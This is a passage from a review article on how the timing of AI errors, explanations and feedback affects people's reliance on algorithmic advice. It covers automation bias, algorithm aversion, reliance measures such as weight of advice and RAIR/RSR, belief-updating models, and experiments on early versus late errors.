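# How the order of training, explanations and feedback affects reliance on algorithmic advice

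## What are automation bias and algorithm aversion, and how is reliance measured?

A radiologist judges a mammogram normal, but a program that has analysed the same image marks it as suspicious. The radiologist must decide whether to change the reading without knowing whether the program is right. Keeping the reading could leave a cancer untreated, and changing it could send a healthy patient for a needless biopsy.

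*Over-reliance* is following wrong advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting correct advice. These terms describe single decisions, while automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies behind them. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it more simply as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, often after seeing it err, while accepting equal or worse advice from a human. Some experiments find the reverse, *algorithm appreciation*, in which people give advice more weight when they believe an algorithm produced it.

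Automation bias and algorithm aversion are not quite opposites, because researchers detect them with different comparisons. For automation bias, they compare a user's decision with the other evidence the user had. For aversion or appreciation, they compare how people treat an algorithm with how they treat a human adviser. A person can therefore prefer an algorithm to a human adviser and still use the algorithm too little.

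### Following a wrong instruction

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the early experiments on automation bias in 1999. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA on the same research. Eighty undergraduates flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid, a display that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers scripted the aid so that, across 100 events, it failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on six more. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so they could have caught every failure by checking the instruments.

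Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one of them followed none. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gave the published results as 41% against 3% for the missed events and about 65% for the wrong instructions. Researchers call missing an event the aid didn't announce an omission error, and following a wrong instruction a commission error. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that imperfect decision aids lead to both.

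The evidence on omission errors is stronger because it includes a comparison group. The 65% figure for following wrong instructions has no baseline, since students without the aid had no instructions from it to follow. Overall, students with the aid did better, handling 88.67 of the 100 events correctly against 83.68 for the others. Automation bias implies that an aid introduces errors people would not otherwise have made, even if they do better with it overall.

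Skitka's team rotated the flights through twelve orders so that any effect of sequence would cancel out. As a result, the averages cannot show whether a student who received a wrong instruction on the first flight checked the gauges more carefully on later ones.

More capable systems have not eliminated over-reliance, which was still common in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Participants worked with an AI that drew its advice from several modalities, or kinds of input. When the advice was wrong, they correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time, and 37.7% when it came with a written explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The task differs too much from Skitka's to compare the rates.

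### Abandoning the better forecaster

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) examined the opposite failure in five studies with 2,367 participants. Their algorithm was a statistical model built from the same data the participants saw. In Study 1, 361 people played an admissions officer and forecast how well business students had done, as a percentile among their classmates. One group made 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each. A second group saw the model's 15 forecasts and the true results. A third saw their own forecasts, the model's and the results side by side, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then made a single choice between using their own forecasts or the model's for all ten new students in the next round, which paid a bonus of one dollar for every forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

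People who had seen the model perform chose it significantly less often than people who had not, even though it was more accurate. Among those who saw both sets of forecasts, the model's were off by 23.1 percentiles on average and the participants' own by 26.7. Three more studies found the same effect. In two of them, the task was to rank US states by airline passengers, and the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the model. In the third, people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so pride in their own forecasts cannot fully explain the effect.

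Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 participants who saw both forecasters saw the model outperform the human. Even these participants chose the model less often than people who had never seen it forecast, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four comparisons (p = .11). Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after the same mistake. The confidence ratings are consistent with this explanation. In Study 1, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model. Seeing human forecasts go wrong significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one of the four studies that tested it.

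Participants saw the model's good and bad forecasts in random order before choosing whether to use the model. The experiments therefore show that exposure to an imperfect algorithm affects reliance, but not that an early error reduces reliance more than a late one.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported an apparently contrary result. In their Experiment 1A, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, when the true weight was 164. Some read that the advice came from other participants, and others read that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true because the advice was an average of 415 earlier guesses. People moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people.

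These participants appreciated the algorithm but relied on it too little. Logg and colleagues note that a person who receives advice from one randomly chosen stranger should usually move about halfway toward that advice. These participants should have moved further, because their advice was the average of 415 guesses, but they moved only 45% of the way.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Neither had Dietvorst's control groups, which, as Logg and colleagues point out, chose the algorithm more often than the human. The 2015 paper did not show a general dislike of algorithms, though many later writers cited it as proof of one. The two papers also differed in how participants could respond. Dietvorst's had to bet on either the model or a human, while Logg's could shift an estimate a little. When Logg and colleagues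 had people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, appreciation of the algorithm weakened. It was also weaker among national security professionals, who gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

An obvious remaining test is to keep the procedure in which people adjust an estimate, but let them know that the algorithm is good but imperfect. In a 2025 conference talk, *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, Schultze described a preregistered study (its plan was on record before data collection) under conditions meant to be ideal for aversion. People still gave more weight to the algorithm. Schultze also judged that the few studies of this type that do report aversion have methodological problems. The abstract gives no sample size or effect size, so the finding is weak evidence on its own. It agrees, however, with older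 work that Logg and colleagues cite, in which people still preferred an "expert system" after seeing it err. The most likely reading is that seeing errors produces aversion mainly when people must choose outright between the algorithm and a human, and less reliably when they can decide how much of the advice to take. An experiment on early and late errors could then give different results depending on whether participants choose an advisor or adjust an estimate.

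### Answer, advice, answer

Logg and Schultze used a procedure that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. The user answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again. Because only the advice comes between the two answers, researchers can attribute any change to it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found this two-step procedure in 20.

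When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 152. The guess has moved 9 of the 20 pounds between it and the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.45. A value of 0 means the user ignored the advice, and a value of 1 means the user adopted it. Logg and colleagues counted anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1.

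Many tasks have no middle ground. A review is genuine or fake, a borrower will repay or default. For these, researchers count switches. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, use this definition:

Switch fraction = decisions in which the user switched to the AI's answer ÷ decisions in which the user at first disagreed with the AI

The switch fraction measures reliance and is silent on whether the reliance was wise. *Appropriate reliance* means following the advice when it is right and keeping one's own answer when the advice is wrong, and Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures for it. They are called relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

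RAIR = cases in which the user changed a wrong first answer to the AI's correct one ÷ all cases in which the first answer was wrong and the AI was right

RSR = cases in which the user kept a correct first answer against wrong advice ÷ all cases in which the first answer was right and the AI was wrong

An ideal user scores 1 on both measures. They exclude cases in which the user and the AI agreed from the start because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains, nobody can tell whether the user relied on the AI or reached the same answer independently.

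For example, a user might disagree with the AI on ten yes-or-no questions. In six cases, the user's first answer is wrong and the AI is right, and the user switches in three, so RAIR is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5. In the other four, the user's first answer is right and the AI is wrong, and the user keeps the first answer in three, so RSR is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. The user switches four times in all, three times to the right answer and once to the wrong one, so the switch fraction is 0.4. Six of the ten final answers are correct.

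Now let the same user become warier and switch only three times. The switch fraction falls to 0.3 whichever switch disappears, but the consequences differ:

| What the user does | Switch fraction | RAIR | RSR | Correct final answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three good switches, one bad | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 6 |
| Gives up the bad switch | 0.3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 7 |
| Gives up one good switch | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 5 |
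| Always follows the AI | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 6 |
| Never follows the AI | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 4 |

The same drop in switching improves decisions in one row and worsens them in the next. A finding that people switched less often after meeting an early error therefore shows that they relied less on the AI, but not whether they decided worse. Accuracy alone is also insufficient because it doesn't measure how well people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The user in the top row, who can do this to some extent, gets six answers right, but so does someone who follows the AI every time without distinguishing between the two.

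In practice, an intervention can raise one of the two measures and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR by 0.3% to 32.9% compared with explanations that listed the features behind the prediction. They also lowered RSR by 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation. People corrected more of their own mistakes but also gave up more of their own correct answers, so the examples would have looked like a success if only RAIR had been measured.

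RAIR and RSR have two weaknesses as measures of how a user's reliance changes over time. First, each is calculated from only some of the cases. In the worked example, RSR is based on four decisions, so changing one moves it by 0.25. Splitting the session into early and late halves would leave even fewer decisions in each. Second, the answers users give before seeing the advice may change as the session goes on. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with help from an AI. After registering their plan, they noticed that repeated contact with the AI could influence these initial answers, so they added the trial number to their analysis. If early advice changes later initial answers, it also changes which cases count towards RAIR and RSR.

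Papers also differ in what they count as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that used RAIR and RSR and ten that used an older scheme, in which any wrong final answer that matches wrong advice counts as over-reliance. The older scheme includes cases where the user had already chosen the same wrong answer before seeing the advice, which Schemmer and colleagues would exclude. Over-reliance rates from the two groups of studies therefore can't be compared directly.

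### Trust, confidence and accuracy

*Reliance* is behaviour, whereas *trust* is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Raees and Papangelis insist on the distinction because either can occur without the other. A person may trust a system mainly because it agrees with them, or distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway.

Aviation Today described simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire, but virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine because of the message. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Students in Skitka's study showed a milder mismatch between belief and behaviour. They underestimated the monitoring aid, guessing that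 it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, yet they relied on it too much when it was wrong, obeying most of its incorrect instructions.

Questionnaire answers about reliance are related to people's behaviour, but far too weakly to substitute for measuring it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation between how much people said they relied on the AI and how often they followed its advice (r = .425), meaning that one accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other. So when a study reports that an early error damaged trust, reliance may or may not have fallen too.

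*Confidence* can mean how sure users are of a particular decision, of their own ability, or of the AI, and these do not rise and fall together. One of Dietvorst's studies varied the rules for earning a bonus. When forecasts earned money for landing within 20 percentiles of the truth, a generous margin, participants rated their confidence in their own forecasts at 3.20, against 2.67 under stricter rules. They chose the model less often because they were more confident in themselves, even though their confidence in the model hardly differed (2.84 against 2.73). Most participants who were equally confident in the model and in the human bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform.

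*Accuracy*, the share of final answers that are correct, depends on all of this and on how good the advice was. A user with poor judgment about when to follow an AI can still score well if the AI is nearly always right, so a change in accuracy is hard to interpret unless researchers held the quality of the advice constant.

An *order effect*, a difference in judgment or behaviour caused only by the sequence in which people meet the same material, is even harder to measure. Researchers have to give each group the same cases, advice and number of errors, change only the sequence, and then compare the groups on identical decisions. Otherwise a group that has just met a run of errors may look warier simply because it has had more bad advice to reject. Few experiments on reliance come close to this. Raees and Papangelis found that most treat reliance as fixed, and that its development over time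 remains little explored.

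## Why might the order of experience change reliance?

Researchers study three kinds of order. The first is the order in which the system's good and bad outputs appear. A user may see its mistakes in the first hour or only after weeks of correct answers. The second is the order of training examples. An instructor can show the cases a system handles well before or after the ones it gets wrong. The third is the order of steps within a single decision. Users may form their own judgment before or after they see the advice, read an explanation early or late, and learn the correct answer immediately or never.

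The order of steps matters, unsurprisingly, because a doctor who sees the advice first has different information while thinking about the case. It is harder to explain why moving an error from the first day to the last would change reliance, since the user ends up having seen the same outputs. Most of the theory addresses this second question.

### A user for whom order leaves no trace

Imagine a user who wants to know how often a system is right and begins with no idea, treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Statisticians call this starting point a uniform prior. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives:

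Estimated accuracy = (successes + 1) ÷ (outputs seen + 2)

After six successes and one failure, the estimate is 7/9, or 0.78. The formula uses only the totals, so the estimate is the same whenever the failure occurs. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) calls this path independence and uses it as a benchmark for real users.

Order does affect the estimate along the way. If the failure comes first, the estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.33, a drop of 0.17. If it comes last, six successes have already raised the estimate to 0.875, and the failure brings it down to 0.78, a drop of 0.10. The size of each step explains the difference:

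Change in estimate = (outcome − old estimate) ÷ (outputs seen, including this one, + 2)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The late failure is further below the current estimate than the early one, but it lowers the estimate less because the divisor has grown from 3 to 9. Finding that an early error does more immediate damage is therefore not enough to show a bias, since a perfectly rational newcomer would react the same way, having less experience to go on.

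The benchmark also assumes that the system's accuracy stays constant. Companies update their software, and a user who suspects a change has good reason to give recent outputs more weight.

Biswas and colleagues compared 240 American adults with this kind of benchmark. A simulated assistant gave scripted answers that were right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and rated how likely the AI was to be right next time. The researchers had also asked how each rating would change after the AI gave one correct answer and after it gave one wrong one, and used the responses to work out how firmly each person held the starting belief. Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but at about half the Bayesian rate.

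Slow learning of this sort does not by itself favour early experience. Someone who always moved half the Bayesian distance would be at 0.64 instead of 0.78 after the seven outputs, whatever their order. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* reaches a similar conclusion for a task where people see a series of coloured beads and judge which hidden box they came from. Giving all new evidence too much or too little weight produces no order effect, but giving too little weight to one's existing belief makes later evidence more influential (a recency effect).

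### The belief-adjustment model

The best-known account of how order could matter comes from the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn, who published their belief-adjustment model in 1992. On their account people do not keep a tally. They hold a current belief and adjust it for each new item. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, write the rule like this, with the symbols put into words:

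New belief = old belief + weight × (strength of the evidence − reference point)

In the simplest version the reference point is 0 and the strength of the evidence runs from −1 to 1. The weight depends on the direction of the news:

Weight for good news = 1 − old belief

Weight for bad news = old belief

When a person already has a high opinion of a system, a failure can lower that opinion much more than another success can raise it. Ibrahim and Shehata, in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call this a contrast or surprise effect.

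Suppose that a success has a strength of 0.2 and a failure −0.4. Each success then closes 20% of the gap between the current belief and 1, and each failure removes 40% of the current belief. The values are only for illustration. Starting from 0.5, the same seven outputs now lead to very different places:

| Position of the one failure | Bayesian estimate before and after the failure | Final Bayesian estimate | Adjusted belief before and after the failure | Final adjusted belief |
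|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 to 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.50 to 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Fourth | 0.80 to 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.74 to 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Last | 0.875 to 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 to 0.52 | 0.52 |

This is a large recency effect. The table also points to a way to tell the two accounts apart. The failure does the most immediate damage for the Bayesian user when it comes first, but under belief adjustment it does the most when it comes last, causing a drop of 0.35 rather than the 0.20 it causes when it comes first.

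The effect arises only when good and bad news are mixed. After one success and one failure, the final beliefs under the two orders differ by the product of the two strengths, here 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, whatever the starting belief. Successes alone lead to the same final belief in any order, because each one multiplies the remaining distance to 1 by a fixed fraction. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) set out this prediction for auditors, who collect evidence about a company's accounts piece by piece. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested the model and found recency when the evidence was mixed. The effect was larger when the items differed more in value, as the product rule implies, and it persisted despite training meant to help people understand the task.

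Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency only under some conditions. The figures above assume that people revise their belief after every item. If people give only one judgment at the end of a short and simple series, Hogarth and Einhorn expected them to start from the first item and make a single adjustment for everything that followed. That adjustment tends to be too small, which produces primacy. Long series should also push towards primacy, because people become less responsive as evidence accumulates or their attention flags.

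In experiments on AI advice, the timing of trust ratings may affect whether early or late outputs have more influence. Asking for a rating after every output may encourage recency, while asking only at the end may encourage primacy. Two laboratories could therefore show people the same outputs and report opposite order effects.

A theory that fits either result is useful only if researchers say beforehand which conditions apply. The simplest version also leaves out people's beliefs about where the evidence came from. Barnett and colleagues tested whether these beliefs matter in an online game with 723 participants, which did not involve AI. Two contestants could see five sticks hidden from a judge, and each could show the judge one. The judge had to decide whether the sticks averaged more or less than five inches. One contestant earned a reward for a verdict of "longer" and the other for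 "shorter". About two-thirds of participants expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these participants saw a stick that barely supported the contestant's case, their belief in that case fell to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. Among the other participants, it stayed at 50.1.

The simplest belief-adjustment rule cannot produce that fall in belief, because under it any supporting evidence raises belief at least a little. It fitted the results worst of the models compared. A variant in which evidence must meet a minimum standard fitted much better. This pattern probably extends to training examples. If users believe that a vendor picked the examples to impress them, an unimpressive first one may count against the product.

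### Why early experience might stick

Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting value, is the usual explanation for primacy. The term has two meanings in this field. In the first, the anchor is the advice on a single case. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, treats this as part of automation bias when users fail to move away from faulty output or abandon a correct judgment because of it. It cites a 2022 study in which general practitioners assessed cancer risk with an average weight of advice of about 0.54, and interprets this as moderate anchoring. That interpretation seems too quick, since moving halfway towards good advice can be the right response.

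Over a series of cases, the user's initial opinion of the system acts as the anchor. If the system starts badly, the user forms a low opinion of it, and later successes raise that opinion too little. It is less clear how long this effect lasts. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* reports that in a game where people decided pump by pump how far to inflate a balloon, recent outcomes weakened the influence of first experiences on risk-taking, so both can apparently matter in the same session.

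Confirmation bias could preserve an early opinion of a system by changing how people interpret later evidence. A user who distrusts the system may attribute a correct answer to luck, and one who admires it may dismiss a mistake as a rare exception. This requires some ambiguity, which explanations may add and prompt, clear feedback should reduce. Confirmation bias does not necessarily produce primacy, in which earlier information has more influence. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* notes that researchers commonly link the two, but its mathematical model of the bias mostly produces recency, in which later information has more influence.

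One mechanism can change reliance even when people reason correctly about the evidence they have. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) called it the hot stove effect, after a cat that sat on a hot stove and then avoided cold ones too. People who have a bad experience with something tend to stop trying it, so they never find out that they were unlucky. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that learners correct their overestimates, because they keep choosing the option and get worse results than they expected, but fail to correct their underestimates.

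Suppose the same Bayesian user consults the system only while its estimated accuracy is at least 0.5. If the failure comes first, the estimate drops to 0.33 and the user stops before seeing the six successes. If the failure comes last, the estimate is 0.78 and the user continues. The order of the outputs determines whether the user keeps consulting the system, even though every calculation is correct. A system that is right six times in seven would lose one in seven such users after the first output. Denrell shows that the bias appears even if people consult a disappointing option less often instead of abandoning it.

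To correct an overestimate, people also need to see the system's mistakes. Someone who follows wrong advice without checking it, and never learns the outcome, may go on overrating the system indefinitely.

The design of many laboratory experiments prevents the hot stove effect. In the study by Biswas and colleagues, participants saw the AI's answer after every round, even when they had chosen to answer themselves. The judge-advisor procedure also shows people the advice whether they want it or not. Such an experiment might find that the loss of trust from an early error fades within the hour. At work, an employee who switched the tool off after the same error would never see the later outputs that could have restored their trust.

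### The same outcomes from an AI, a person and dice

Whether people care about the timing of successes may depend on what they think produced them. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, tested this in an online experiment in April and May 2025. They recruited 900 people and dropped the fastest and slowest 5%, as their registered plan specified, leaving 810. Everyone saw the same 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure. One group read that the outcomes were from stock-price predictions by an AI model (ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot), another that a human forecaster had made the predictions, and a third that the outcomes came from dice rolls against a hidden threshold. After each sequence, participants decided whether to count on the ninth outcome being a success.

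Many of the sequences were paired with their reverse. In one pair, both sequences had six successes out of eight, but one began with four successes in a row and the other ended with them. Any difference between the two answers therefore had to come from when the successes occurred.

The number of successes affected people's expectations much more than their timing. Moving from mostly failures to mostly successes raised the share of people who expected the next outcome to be a success by 56 percentage points for the AI, 61 for human forecasters and 30 for dice. With dice, people were 13.6 points less likely to expect a success when the earlier successes had come late. The average difference was close to zero for the AI and the human forecasters, although a regression showed that late successes made people slightly less likely to expect another from the AI.

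The dice result is a form of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that luck is due to turn. Late successes lowered expectations, so a researcher studying order effects who looked only at the final judgments would record a primacy effect, even though the participants may have been paying close attention to the latest outcomes.

The experiment is evidence that order need not matter much for AI advice when people can see the whole record at once. But it leaves out most of what might make order matter in practice. Participants did not have to remember anything, received no advice on a decision of their own, and could not stop watching after a bad start. Herold and colleagues also measured beliefs about the next outcome, not reliance.

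A later stage came closer to measuring reliance. Participants learned how many of their own 24 guesses had been right, then chose an AI or a human as the source of one more sequence. The researchers had arranged the answers so that typical guesses did well for half the sample and badly for the other half. In the AI group, 65% chose the AI after the favourable version and 47% after the unfavourable one, compared with 75% and 88% in the human group and 79% and 84% in the dice group, which had seen neither forecaster. People who had watched an AI succeed exactly half the time were therefore much less willing to choose it than the dice group. Those who had watched human forecasters with the same record were no less willing than the dice group to choose a human. This looks like the pattern Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015, although some people in the AI group may have just wanted to try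 the other source.

### What a sound test needs

To isolate the effect of order, a study must randomly assign people to groups that differ only in the sequence they see. Outside the laboratory, the people who see a system's errors early are often its first adopters, who differ from later users in many other ways.

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this standard. In its first experiment, 359 people checked 40 blurred photographs in which a fictitious image classifier had supposedly drawn a box around a face, and they either confirmed or moved each box. The boxes were right on 60% of the photographs in all three groups, but accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the third.

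The constant group, which saw the classifier's errors spread evenly, is needed to interpret a difference between the other two groups. If people who see errors early end up relying less on the classifier than people who see them late, early errors may have lowered reliance or early successes may have raised it. Comparing both groups with the constant group shows which happened. In this study, the differences were small. On difficult photographs with wrong boxes, the participants' own boxes overlapped the classifier's by 19% in the improving group and 24% in both of the others, which hints that early errors made people slightly warier.

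Even this design has two weaknesses. Everyone within a group saw the photographs in the same fixed order, so a quirk of that order could be mistaken for an effect of the errors. Most of the wrong boxes also came early for one group and late for another, which makes the effects of order hard to separate from those of practice and tiredness. To remedy both problems, researchers can compare all the groups directly on a block of identical trials after the last error.

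The second experiment, with 354 people, had such a block in its final session, which was the same for everyone, and average agreement with the classifier was almost identical across the groups, at 0.63, 0.62 and 0.61. But the boxes in the opening session had been right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group, so the groups had seen different evidence rather than the same evidence in a different order. Participants had also just heard that the model had been updated, which gave them a good reason to judge it afresh. A cleaner test would combine the equal totals of the first experiment with the identical final session of the second.

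That final block has to be fairly long, because a user who saw the error early has always had more time to recover from it. In the worked example, the belief-adjustment model predicts a gap of 0.30 between the two orders after seven outputs. If both users then saw six more successes, the gap would shrink to 0.08. A single trust rating immediately after the last error would measure the effect at its largest, while an average over a long session could hide it. Researchers therefore need to report how reliance changes from trial to trial.

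Researchers also need to plan for carry-over, the influence of earlier conditions on later ones. Putting every participant through both orders would save money, but beliefs formed during the first would affect how people respond to the second. In the study by Biswas and colleagues, participants who ended one task with 10 points more belief in the AI started the next with 3 to 4 points more, on average, even though the tasks were unrelated and the AI's accuracy on them was very different. Giving each person only one order avoids this problem.

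Carry-over also affects ordinary trials of AI assistance. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use an algorithm. Many trials show the advice on some cases, chosen at random, and hide it on the rest. A doctor who handles a case unaided in such a trial has already used the tool on earlier cases, so the unaided cases don't show how doctors would perform if they had never used it. Wang and Baiocchi show that the resulting estimates are biased if users become more dependent on the tool, tire of its alerts, or learn when to trust it.

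They propose measuring four effects at any point in a trial. In an invented example, doctors who have never had the tool diagnose 70% of cases correctly, doctors using it for the first time 80%, doctors who have had it all along 74%, and doctors who have just lost it 65%.

| Effect | Comparison | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Always had the tool, against never had it | +4 points |
| Immediate | Using it for the first time, against never had it | +10 points |
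| Habituation | Always had it, against using it for the first time | −6 points |
| Skilling | Just lost it after steady use, against never had it | −5 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Reporting only the 4-point gain would leave out that the tool at first produced a 10-point gain, and that the doctors had become worse at working without it.

Wang and Baiocchi recommend a "stepped double wedge" design for estimating all four. Some people have the tool throughout, some never have it, some receive it at staggered dates, and some start with it and lose it at staggered dates. The design assumes that the algorithm does not change during the trial. The design varies when people have the tool but not when the tool makes mistakes, so a study of early and late errors would also have to randomly assign the tool's users to different sequences of errors.

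## Does an early error reduce reliance more than a late one?

Two experiments that measured reliance during use found that a single error in otherwise good advice reduced reliance more when it came early. Two more recent experiments that measured trust by questionnaire found that people trusted the system less when the error came late. These results conflict less than they seem to, because users have more time to regain trust after an early error before they give a final rating.

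### Early errors and reliance

Kim, Yang and Zhang (2023), in *When Algorithms Err*, ran two experiments with a predictive algorithm that made a substantial error. An error when people first started using the algorithm reduced their reliance substantially and lastingly, whereas an error after extended use caused a smaller, temporary drop. When users had more control over how to use the predictions, the timing of the error had no significant effect.

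In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) tracked both trust and reliance as 208 participants evaluated 14 legal cases, before and after receiving algorithmic advice on each. Self-reported trust fell significantly after both early and late errors, then quickly recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after an early error, and it also recovered. The researchers suggest that people build up trust while a system performs well, which makes them more tolerant of a later mistake.

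To show that an early error reduces reliance more than a late one, a study must compare the two falls directly. It is not enough that one fall is significant and the other is not. A larger fall after an early error can be rational. The Bayesian user from the previous section lowers the estimate more after an early error, so some of what looks like oversensitivity may be ordinary caution.

In a robot experiment, people's trust changed more when the robot succeeded earlier in the task. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) calls this a primacy effect, but early successes also move the Bayesian user's estimate more than later ones do, so the same objection applies.

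Kim's and Kahr's results differ on how long an early error reduces reliance. The reduction could last if people who stop relying on an algorithm also stop noticing when it is right (the hot stove effect). Kahr's participants received advice on the later cases whether they trusted it or not, so they kept seeing evidence that could restore their trust.

### Late errors and trust

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested a simulated image classifier in September 2024. Their 364 participants imagined being either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children from harmful pictures. Each participant saw how the classifier labelled 14 images. Most saw one false alarm, in which it flagged a harmless image as dangerous. The false alarm came on the first image,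 on the last, or at a random point in between, and a comparison group saw no error. The researchers also varied the severity of the error, which 117 other people had rated for each image.

Participants rated their trust once, on a five-point scale, after the last image. The average was 3.01 when the error came last and 3.11 when it came first, a very small difference. Severity mattered more, as trust after an error on the last image averaged 2.72 if the error was severe and 3.35 if it was mild.

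In the main analysis, timing had a significant effect (p < .001), and so did the interaction between timing and severity (p = .005). But this analysis counted "never" as one of the timings, so part of the effect came from the difference between seeing an error and seeing none. Without the error-free groups, the effects of timing (p = .047) and severity (p = .043) were only just significant, and the interaction was no longer significant (p = .08).

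Individual groups differed significantly only in the military role. There, a severe error on the last image left trust 0.91 points lower than a mild error on the last image, and 0.74 points lower than a mild error on the first. Neither comparison isolates the effect of timing, which would require comparing a severe error on the last image with an equally severe one on the first. Freel and colleagues do not list that comparison among their significant differences. Their experiment is good evidence that people distrust a system that has just made a serious mistake, but weaker evidence that they would have trusted it more had the same mistake come first.

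The participants' comments show some recovery after the early error. One moderator who saw the error first described the classifier as going from a bad tool to a surprisingly good one. Some people in the military role were less forgiving, and one argued that the later correct answers meant nothing because the system could still make substantial mistakes. Freel and colleagues did not measure reliance, so we don't know whether these two people would have used the classifier differently.

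In *When the AI is wrong*, Mesters (2025) measured trust and reliance in a simulated chemical plant. Participants estimated what percentage of an image was orange pixels, which stood for a reactive substance in a container. They then saw a simulated AI assistant's recommendation and gave a final estimate. The advice was wrong on 10% of trials, either early or late in the session, and 197 people remained in the analysis. People rated the assistant as significantly more trustworthy when the advice had been wrong early, but reliance, measured as weight of advice, did not differ significantly between the groups. Mesters had predicted that early errors would do more harm to both.

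Mesters wonders whether most participants failed to notice the errors. That might explain why reliance did not differ, but unnoticed errors could not have changed the trust ratings. People may instead have noticed the mistake and rated the assistant as less trustworthy, but kept using its advice because they found it hard to judge the share of orange pixels by eye.

A single error may also affect what people report more than it affects their less deliberate reactions. In the six studies in *Judging robot ability* (2,660 people), participants played a competitive game against a robot. Their explicit ratings of its competence changed in response to isolated odd behaviour, but their implicit impressions, which researchers measure indirectly, changed only when unexpected behaviour was moderately common. Implicit impressions are not the same as reliance, but the result shows that a questionnaire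 can detect the effect of a rare event that other measures miss.

### What differs between the experiments

The four experiments on AI advice differ in several ways, any of which might explain why early errors appear to reduce reliance more in some experiments and late errors in others.

| Study | Measure | Time between error and measurement | Size of the error | User's control over the advice | More harmful error |
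|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Reliance | Tracked after the error | Substantial | Compared less with more | Early, but no difference with more control |
| Kahr and colleagues | Trust and reliance | Tracked over 14 cases | One kind of isolated error | Could revise each answer | Early |
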